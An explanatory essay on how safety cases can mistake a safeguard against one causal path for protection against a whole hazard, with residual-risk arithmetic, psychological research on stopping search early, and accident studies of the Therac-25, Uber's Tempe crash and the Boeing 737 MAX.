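# Single-mitigation fixation and the hazards that safety cases miss

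## What a safety case claims and what one safeguard can cover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to write them too. In much of a safety case, engineers name something that could go wrong, describe their safeguard against it, and present tests to show that the safeguard works. Single-mitigation fixation is the mistake of treating a safeguard against one way harm can arise as if it prevented the harm altogether. The phrase is descriptive and is not an established term in safety engineering.

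### Losses, hazards and causal paths

A loss is an outcome the people concerned will not accept, such as a toddler being poisoned by tablets at home. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, also count pollution and leaks of sensitive information as losses. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. In the toddler's home, the hazard is a harmful quantity of tablets within reach of the child when nobody is watching. On most days this causes no harm, because the child is asleep or busy with something else. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they control only some of what turns one into the other. The designers of a chemical plant can influence whether it releases toxic gas, but whether the gas reaches a nearby town also depends on the wind, which they cannot control.

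A causal path is one way a hazard can come about. The child may work open a closed bottle, a parent may leave the bottle open by the sink or drop a tablet on the kitchen floor, or a grandmother may tip her week's tablets into a plastic organiser and leave it on the bedside table. The hazard is the same each time. The *STPA Handbook* warns analysts against recording a cause as a hazard. "Brake failure" is a cause, while a vehicle too close to an obstacle is a hazard. An analyst who records "child opens the bottle" as the hazard has left out the organiser, so a good cap will seem sufficient.

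A safeguard, or mitigation, is a design feature, training step, rule or human check meant to block a causal path or limit its effects. The cap is a safeguard. Its designed-for failure, the path its makers built it for and tested it against, is a small child trying to open a properly closed container. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards, including the risk from causal paths that nobody has listed.

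A cap cannot keep a child away from tablets that someone has already taken out of the bottle. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who called five US poison centres in 2017 because a child aged five or under had got hold of tablets or similar medicines. The survey covered 4,496 cases. Someone had already removed the tablets from their original packaging in 51.5% of exposures to prescription drugs and 20.8% of exposures to over-the-counter products. Across both groups, an adult had moved the tablets to another container in 489 cases, and two-thirds of the time that container was a pill organiser. The most common reason callers gave for moving them was to help someone remember to take the medicine.

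The cap is still a useful safeguard. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a medical review, credits child-resistant packaging with a fall of nearly 45% in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five. The poison-centre callers were describing events that happened despite caps, so the packaging had already kept many closed-bottle cases out of the sample. As a safeguard prevents more of the harm on its own path, other paths account for a larger share of the harm that remains.

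### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, the evidence is the test results and analyses that bear on it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The context defines the claim's terms and where the claim applies. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump "is adequately safe for routine use". The context is a design document that identifies the pump, treatment guidelines that define routine use, and a definition of "adequately safe", which means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as low as is reasonably practicable.

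The makers then argue hazard by hazard. Their hazard log, a running list of the hazards they have identified, has three entries: blood sugar below the safe minimum, blood sugar above the safe maximum, and infection. They turn each entry into a smaller claim and keep dividing claims until every one rests directly on evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation, though plain sentences can express the same content. The reasoning is mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim more probable but does not prove it.

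One branch of the pump's case, completed here with invented details, might read as follows:

> The pump does not lower a patient's blood sugar below the safe minimum if the patient uses it as the treatment guidelines describe. Blood sugar falls too low when the pump delivers more insulin than the prescription allows, and a limiter stops delivery at the prescribed dose. In 1,000 bench trials, testers made the pump over-deliver, and the limiter stopped it 990 times.

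The first sentence holds the claim and its context, the second the argument, and the third the evidence. Even if all the evidence is accurate, the branch is incomplete, because the argument addresses only one causal path and the claim covers the whole hazard. A carer may type the wrong prescription into the pump, and the limiter will then enforce the wrong dose. The hazard can also arise when a patient receives the right dose but skips lunch. The top claim can have the same gap, because it covers only "identified" hazards and is therefore only as complete as the hazard log.

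### From nuclear licensing to frontier AI

Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to 1965. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, a plant needs a licence to operate, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002). *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) dates the start to the 1970s instead, when a UK committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and went out of date almost at once. The earlier date probably marks a licence condition in one industry, and the later one a wider shift in British regulation towards setting goals and leaving operators to show how they meet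 them.

The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. On 6 July 1988, a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulation should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations adopting some of the inquiry's main recommendations followed in 1992 (Health and Safety Executive, Britain, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

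Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, more than from the resulting document. One of his examples is a 1970s platform that its owners had modified to take an extra pipeline. It had been running without emergency shutdown valves on long stretches of its pressure-relief pipework. The operator realised this only while preparing the safety case, and spent some £6 million fixing it.

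Safety cases have since been taken up in rail, aviation, car making, medical devices and defence. Among AI developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research programme in 2024. Feakins and colleagues dispute how closely the AI versions follow the originals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and includes forms of argument particular to frontier AI, such as the inability argument, that a model lacks the skill to do a given kind of harm. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to an earlier stage, training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage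 of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it will be harder to argue as rigorously about AI models as about aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed in.

### Fixation and two other errors

People can take "the safeguard didn't work" to mean several things, and it helps to separate them before looking at accidents.

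Sometimes a safeguard fails at its own job, as when a toddler opens a cap that an adult had closed properly. US law allows for this. *Chasing red herrings*, a study of how long children take to open child-resistant containers, quotes the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, which defines such packaging as "significantly difficult" for children under five to open and explicitly does not require it to defeat every child. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* describes the cap as delaying a child until an adult steps in. The same review reports that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances kept in compliant packaging, although that figure alone does not distinguish caps that children defeated from caps that adults had left loose.

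A safeguard can also create a new hazard. A cap might be so stiff that a man with arthritis cannot get at his heart tablets. No child is harmed, but the patient goes untreated, a loss the cap's designers may never have listed. The drafters of the 1970 Act evidently anticipated this problem, since their definition also requires that normal adults not find the packaging difficult to use.

Single-mitigation fixation can occur without either kind of fault. Suppose the cap keeps children out, adults open it easily, and the household, manufacturer or regulator concludes that tablets are no longer a danger to toddlers. Every measurement of the cap is correct, but the conclusion about the tablets does not follow from those measurements, so more careful testing of the cap will not reveal the error.

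ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, has a check that roughly corresponds to each of these errors. As van Vroonhoven (2022) explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, a manufacturer must verify that each safeguard is effective, confirm that it has dealt with all the hazardous situations it identified, and make sure that the safeguards introduce no new risks. The second check is meant to counter fixation, but it covers only *identified* situations, so it misses any causal path that nobody identified. The standard partly compensates by requiring manufacturers to gather information once a device is in use and consider whether it suggests a hazard they had missed.

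### The arithmetic of residual risk

The gap between what a safeguard does on its own path and what it does for the whole hazard is easy to put in numbers:

residual risk = Σ *rᵢ* × (1 − *eᵢ*) + *u*

Here *rᵢ* is the rate of harmful events through listed path *i* without the safeguard, *eᵢ* is the fraction of those events the safeguard stops (its effectiveness on that path), and *u* is the rate of harmful events through unlisted paths. The sum runs over all listed paths.

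This example returns to the insulin pump and uses invented figures. Without the limiter, the pump's makers could expect 100 episodes of dangerously low blood sugar a year across all its users. Sixty would come from the pump delivering too much insulin (path A), 25 from someone entering the wrong prescription (path B), and 15 from paths that nobody on the team has listed, perhaps including skipped meals. The limiter stops 99% of the path A episodes and has no effect on the others.

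| Path | Events a year without the limiter | Share the limiter stops | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the pump over-delivers | 60 | 99% | 0.6 |
| B: wrong prescription entered | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| Unlisted | 15 | 0% | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 59.4% | 40.6 |

The limiter prevents 99% of the 60 events a year it can act on, but 40.6 events a year remain, so it has cut the total by 59%. A perfect limiter would still leave 40. Raising its effectiveness from 99% to 99.9% would prevent about half an event a year, whereas a check on prescriptions that caught only half the errors on path B would prevent 12.5. Adding a second limiter behind the first couldn't bring the total below 40 either, since both would act on the same 60 events.

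The other two errors also affect this calculation. If the limiter doesn't work as intended, *e* for path A is lower than its makers believe. If it creates a new hazard, say by cutting off insulin that a patient needs, the total gains another term.

The formula is a simplification. It counts every event as equally bad, but ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a careful analyst would weight each path by the harm it does. It also puts each event on a single path and assumes that blocking one path does not send events down another. Finally, it counts no benefit from the safeguard on unlisted paths, which can understate the safeguard's value. For example, keeping tablets in a locked cabinet prevents many harms that the owner never thought of. But a developer who wants to claim such a benefit in a safety case needs evidence for it, and tests of the listed paths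 do not provide it.

In all 1,000 bench trials, the testers made the pump over-deliver, so every trial came from path A. The limiter halted the over-delivery in 990 of them, and the makers report 99%. The usual confidence interval for path A runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. A hundred thousand more trials of the same kind would narrow that range around 99% but would not move it towards 59%, because the test doesn't measure how much of the harm comes by path A. The trials support the claim that the limiter halts 99% of over-deliveries. The claim that it prevents 99% of low-blood-sugar episodes is false, but nothing in the trials would alert a reviewer to the difference.

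If the makers widened the test to draw trials from both listed paths in their true proportions, 60 to 25, the limiter would score about 70%. That is much closer to the true 59% but still too high, because nobody can write a trial for a path that nobody has listed. To measure the true figure, the makers would have to count episodes among patients, whatever the cause, and compare the totals with and without the limiter. Before the pump is in use, they have no such count and can at best estimate the 15 in the table statistically.

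## Why people stop looking once a safeguard is in place

In the insulin pump example, 15 episodes a year came from paths that nobody on the team had listed. A longer search might have found some of those paths. Psychologists have found several reasons why people stop searching early or fail to notice what a list leaves out. They mostly studied students, on tasks quite different from safety engineering, and the evidence is much stronger for some reasons than others.

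### Lists that look complete

A fault tree is a diagram that branches from one failure down to its possible causes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment in which they cut branches off a fault tree to see whether people would allow for the missing causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the method. One group of college students saw a full tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, fuel system, other engine problems, starting system, ignition system, and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two more groups saw trees that each had only three of the named branches plus "All Other Problems". Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the categories on their own diagram.

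The table compares the full tree with the pruned tree, which lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The middle column shows what the group given the pruned tree would have answered if it had moved the missing causes into "other".

| Category | Full tree | Pruned tree, allowing for the missing branches | Pruned tree, actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 53.2 | 53.2 | about 84 |
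| Starting, ignition, mischief | 39.0 | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 46.8 | about 16 |

When causes were removed from a diagram of why a car might fail to start, the share of failures that students assigned to "other" should have grown sixfold, but it only doubled. They gave most of the missing failures to the three causes they could still see, even though their instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A line in a hazard log admitting that the list may be incomplete therefore probably does little good. A second study produced the same result, and people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. When asked directly how complete the diagram was, people rated one with half its causes deleted about as highly as the full one (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985, *Behavioral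 Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*).

The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" as the lay participants. Retellings of the study differ on how much better the mechanics did. In the account most favorable to them, their "other" category rose about half as much as it should have, compared with about a fifth as much for the students. Even by that account, the mechanics overlooked a large share of the causes that the diagram left out.

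Psychologists disagree about the reason. Slovic and his co-authors attribute it to availability, the habit of judging something likely when examples come easily to mind. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes instead that people start by dividing their estimate evenly among the categories they see, then adjust too little. An even split gives "other" about 14 out of 100 with seven categories and 25 with four, so pruning the tree would raise the estimate for "other", but not nearly enough. Across five studies, this bias towards an even split was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

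The two explanations have different consequences for repairing a hazard log. If availability is the problem, naming more causes helps by reminding people of real ones. If people are splitting their estimate by category, dividing "other" into four rows will raise its share even when nobody has learned anything about the pump. *Support Theory* (1994) predicts a similar effect of wording. People judge an event more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen, so "wrong prescription, skipped meal or mistimed dose" will tend to get a higher estimate than "other causes". A reviewer can use this effect to make a colleague less confident that a list is complete, but should not treat the new estimate as a measurement.

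This is the best-tested of the findings here, but it has two limits. Fischhoff and his colleagues compared one group's guesses with another's rather than with repair records, so they showed that the answers were inconsistent but not which were closer to the truth. The participants were also judging a tree that someone else had drawn, which is more like reviewing a safety case than searching for hazards, and the task did not involve a safeguard.

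### Settling on one protective action

In *Evaluation-Dependent Representation in Risk Defusing*, the psychologist Oswald Huber (2017) defines a risk-defusing operator as an extra action that a person expects to remove or reduce the risk of something they are thinking of doing. In Huber's example, a traveller who would like to visit a country with an outbreak of a contagious disease asks whether there is a vaccine. People who find a satisfactory operator for an option that otherwise appeals to them usually choose that option.

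In most of these experiments, participants read a short scenario and ask questions about it, and their questions show what they are looking for. Citing a 2008 study by Bär and Huber, Vangsness and Young (2017) write in *The role of difficulty in dynamic risk mitigation decisions* that people start searching for an operator when the option they want seems too risky, and stop when they find an acceptable one. A traveller who follows that rule has no reason, after finding one, to ask about the drinking water or the roads.

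In three experiments, more than 80% of participants looked first at what was good about each option and only then examined the promising ones for drawbacks. Huber considers this a sensible way to save effort, since there is little point in studying the dangers of a plan nobody wants. But by the time people look for a safeguard, they often have a favourite option and are looking for a way to keep it. They still pay attention to danger. In another experiment, 83% searched for an action that would ward off a bad outcome, while 39% searched for one that would improve the chance of a good outcome.

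The evidence that people accept one good operator and move on is reasonably consistent, but much of it comes from a single research group and from written scenarios. Huber's account excludes experts. More importantly for safety work, evidence that people stop looking doesn't show that they stop too soon. To show that, an experimenter would have to put a second serious danger in the scenario and count how many people missed it after dealing with the first.

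Vangsness and Young studied the question with a video game, where people could learn from their losses. In their first experiment, 79 students spent 40 minutes steering a character away from zombies. Every few minutes they chose between a shield, which could block an attack, and a health pack, which repaired the damage afterwards. When the game was harder, players lost more and chose the shield more often. Their choices became more stable with practice. Players could tell quite accurately whether the game had become harder, but exploratory analyses suggested that their losses, rather than these judgments, drove their choice of tool. The game offered only two tools and one kind of enemy, so it can't show when people stop searching for new dangers, but it does suggest that they choose protection against what has already hurt them. The geographer Robert Kates noticed something similar on flood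 plains in 1962. In a passage that Slovic and colleagues quote, he wrote that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about.

The idea closest to single-mitigation fixation is single-action bias, and the evidence for it is thin. The psychologist Elke Weber introduced the term in *Perception and Expectation of Climate Change* (1997), which drew on a survey of farmers in Illinois. Farmers who worried about a warming climate tended to change how they grew their crops, change how they priced them, or support government intervention, but hardly any did more than one of these. Weber proposed that worry prompts the first action, which then relieves the worry whether or not it removes much of the risk. In 2004, Hansen, Marx and Weber reported a similar pattern in Argentina, where farmers who could store grain on their own land were less likely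 to use irrigation or crop insurance.

Both findings are correlations, and both could arise without single-action bias. A farmer with a full grain store needs insurance less because the store can cover a bad season, and the money spent on it is no longer available for irrigation. A survey cannot easily distinguish that farmer from one who has stopped worrying. A better test would assign people a first protective action at random, then measure whether they take a second that is still worthwhile. Such tests are scarce, and related research on climate attitudes is mixed. Some studies have found that hearing about ways to adapt to climate change makes people more willing to help limit it, the opposite of what the bias would lead us to expect. Writers on risk cite single-action bias far more often than researchers test it, so a safety case should not rely on it as an established fact.

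### Variations on the first solution

People who keep working on a problem may still stay close to the first answer they saw. David Jansson and Steven Smith named this design fixation in 1991. *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2022) quotes their definition, "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces. Jansson and Smith asked people to sketch designs for products such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Half saw a picture of an example first, and the other half got only the written problem. The examples had deliberate flaws, including features that broke the brief. People who had seen an example reproduced its features unusually often, and *Exposure effects in design idea generation* notes that this held for four design problems. Some participants copied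 features that their instructions had told them to avoid.

Other researchers have since run many such experiments with students and experienced designers. They often find fixation, but its size varies between studies and they disagree about the cause. Designers may be conforming to the example without realising it, or the example may make some ideas more likely to come to mind. The main limit of this evidence is that the participants were inventing products, not looking for hazards. If the effect carries over, a team that already has a dose limiter will tend to respond to the next incident by adding another limiter, perhaps a faster one or a backup. In the pump example, a second limiter could not bring the total below 40 episodes a year, while even a mediocre check on prescriptions would have prevented 12.5.

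### Investigations and tests that cannot surprise anyone

An organisation's forms and procedures can also end a search, whatever its staff are inclined to do. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight assumed some version of a chain, in which causes and failed barriers lead step by step to an accident. They argued that investigators find the kinds of causes their manual describes, and that the organisation then fixes those causes one at a time. Suppose a patient using the pump skips lunch and collapses, and the investigator's form only has space for the component that failed. The investigator may well replace a worn part and never record the skipped lunch.

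That study examined manuals, so it shows what investigators are told to look for, not what they find. The same three researchers came closer to practice in 2010, when they interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators. They learned that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning the level at which someone already had a remedy. Interviews with 22 people in one country can't establish how common this is, but they are fairly direct evidence that an available fix can determine where an inquiry ends. Most of the pressures the investigators described came from their organisations, not from faulty reasoning.

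Confidence can build up in the same way before a project is finished. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was first being filled. Slovic and colleagues report that a congressional committee blamed the unwarranted confidence of engineers who were certain they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. About one in 300 new dams failed on first filling in that period, yet engineers typically did not calculate the probability that a new dam would fail. The committee was judging with hindsight, but its diagnosis closely fits the error of treating a record of solved problems as evidence about problems not yet found.

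Drew Rae and Rob Alexander call a related condition probative blindness. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), they describe safety activities that make people more confident even though the activity gives them no good grounds for it. A short calculation shows why some tests have this defect. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the pump has a serious unlisted path. The 1,000 bench trials of the limiter would come out the same whether or not that path exists, so afterwards the chance is still 30%. Now suppose nurses spend a month using the pump on simulated patients, and that this would expose such a path half the time if there were one. If the month passes without trouble, the chance falls to

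(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

The month with the nurses has some value as evidence because it could have gone badly. Rae and Alexander rely largely on historical cases, which are good evidence that the condition exists but don't provide an estimate of how much safety work it affects.

### Signs a reviewer can look for

The signs below follow from this research and from the definition of the error. Nobody appears to have tested them as a checklist, and each can have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer should treat them as reasons to ask questions.

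- The team marked the hazard closed on the day the fix shipped. Shipping a fix shows that a safeguard exists. Closing the hazard requires evidence about every other path to it, which rarely arrives on the same day.
- The team built its test set from the incident that prompted the fix. Imagine that a chatbot gave out a customer's address to someone posing as a courier, and that the new test set holds 400 variations on the courier story. A perfect score says very little about callers who pose as the customer's sister.
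- The hazard has taken its name from the cause or the fix. An entry that once read "blood sugar below the safe minimum" now reads "over-delivery" or "limiter fault".
- A hazard has only one path listed under it, or the row for other causes is blank. If the row does contain a number, ask where it came from.
- Meeting notes show that the team chose the safeguard before anyone had listed the causes.
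- Each new incident has led to a stronger version of the same safeguard.
- The causes in an incident report match the boxes on the form, or the fixes the team already had available.
- Nobody has added a path to the log since the fix. There may be none left to find, but someone should be able to say who looked, and for how long.
- Nobody can name a result that would have made the team reopen the hazard. If every possible outcome of a test would have left the hazard closed, the test was not a reason to close it.

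## Four accidents in which the safeguard was built for a different failure

A radiotherapy machine, a self-driving test car, an airliner and a robotaxi each harmed people while a safeguard was in place. In each case, engineers had prepared for a real failure, but the harm happened in a different way. Investigators reconstructed these accidents in enough detail to compare what the engineers had planned for with what happened.

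### The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985–87

The Therac-25, built by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Eleven were in use in Canada and the United States. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. The hazard was that a full-strength beam could reach the patient with the wrong equipment, or none, in its path.

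In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed six massive overdoses from lawsuits and government files. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to stop the beam if something was out of place. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection. Yet its March 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. The analysts considered computer hardware failures and put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion, without explaining the figure.

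The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds, and its display showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice because the machine stopped so often, and kept pressing it until the machine locked. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

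AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the three microswitches that report the turntable's position to the computer. When they simulated a bad switch, they found that a single wrong signal could make the position ambiguous. They changed the design to tolerate one failed switch and had the software check that the turntable was moving properly. The company then told hospitals that the new system was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but admitted in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause.

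Four more overdoses followed. The first was in December 1985 in Yakima, Washington, on a machine that already had the new switch design. A woman's hip turned red in parallel stripes, and hospital staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL told them that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the injury. Leveson and Turner quote the hospital's physicist, who later explained that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the improvement AECL claimed. The staff had relied on a claim about one switch and so did not look for other faults in the machine.

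The two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 came from how the software handled corrections. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electron, and was back at the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable could then be set for the corrected prescription while the beam was still set for the old one. Both patients died. AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault after the first accident. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, reproduced it after the second by working with the operator until he could type as quickly as she did.

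The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator entered the command to proceed at that moment, and a patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

Leveson and Turner think even the Hamilton overdose was probably due to software. If so, making switch errors 100,000 times rarer may have barely reduced the total risk of an overdose.

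The 1983 analysis should have started from the dangerous beam and worked back to how software could produce it. The machine also needed a check that did not depend on the same computer. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer to measure the turntable's position independently. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. AECL did not fit it at the time. The device would probably have caught the fault of January 1987, when the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have prevented the Tyler deaths, because the turntable had apparently moved to the position set by the corrected prescription, but the beam was wrong.

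In 1987 AECL added a circuit that measures the radiation itself and cuts the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the cause, so it protects against software faults that nobody has found. The older Therac-20, which had the same Tyler bug, provides a rough test of the idea. Students learning to use a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago kept blowing its fuses, sometimes three times a week, and Leveson and Turner report that the physicist there traced this to the bug. The machine's independent circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

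The FDA had reached a similar view by February 1987. One of its directors wrote that AECL's plan could reasonably be expected to correct the Tyler faults, but that the agency could not say it was confident about "the safety of the entire system" (Leveson and Turner reprint the memo). AECL had not distinguished between these two claims.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. This table condenses the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

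| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path, or what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
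| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The hold ends; an alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it registered her steady walk across the road as a series of new objects. The software also did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

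Uber's engineers added the one-second hold because they worried about false alarms. A test car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash. During the hold, the software could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take over. The software also limited how hard it would brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, rather than brake as hard as the limit allowed to reduce the force of the impact. The operator got no warning when the hold began, so the first alarm came a fifth of a second before the car hit the woman.

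So Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle everything the software got wrong. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to react. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

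Uber was operating without two available safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had also dropped the second employee from each car about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to record events during a drive.

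Someone at Uber knew about each of the main factors in the accident. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. Supervisors seldom reviewed camera footage, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. An adequate analysis would have combined these facts by listing a person crossing mid-block as a case for the software to handle and estimating how often an operator would be looking away when the software failed to handle it. It would also have considered the decisions about the second employee, the Volvo's brakes and the hold on braking together, since each left more for the remaining operator to do.

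After the crash, Uber made jaywalking a goal the software could assign to a pedestrian, kept an object's history when its label changed, removed the hold, turned the Volvo's braking back on and restored the second employee. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact, which is useful evidence about one crash. The second employee and the Volvo's brakes matter more for failures nobody has listed, because they can help when the software makes a different mistake.

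### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose back down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, meaning the wing was meeting the air at a steep angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

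MCAS was therefore a safeguard, and Boeing also had to consider what would happen if it acted when it shouldn't. Boeing relied on the pilots to counter the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, or to disconnect its electric motor with two cutout switches. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem easily, act at once and follow a memorised procedure, all without exceptional skill or strength. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions. According to Malaysiakini, Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assessment allowed pilots three seconds to respond.

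On these grounds Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. The reasoning was circular, because Boeing chose the rating on the assumption that pilots would cope, and the rating then meant that nobody had to examine that assumption more closely.

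Boeing's testers had moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating what would cause it to move. In the real flights, a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor caused the movement and also set off warnings. The captain's control column shook, as it does when an aircraft is close to a stall, and the crew received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Neither the simulator sessions nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings.

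Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again for the rest of the flight. So pilots could stop MCAS, but even that crew took a while to work out what was happening.

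Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. This strengthened the safeguard Boeing was already relying on. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The flight data suggest that its crew did use the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. Data from the last half-minute suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

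The NTSB criticized Boeing's assumptions because three crews had faced the fault and none had responded as the assessment predicted. One could attribute the outcome to the crew departing from the new instructions, but the NTSB was working from preliminary findings and did not judge the pilots' actions.

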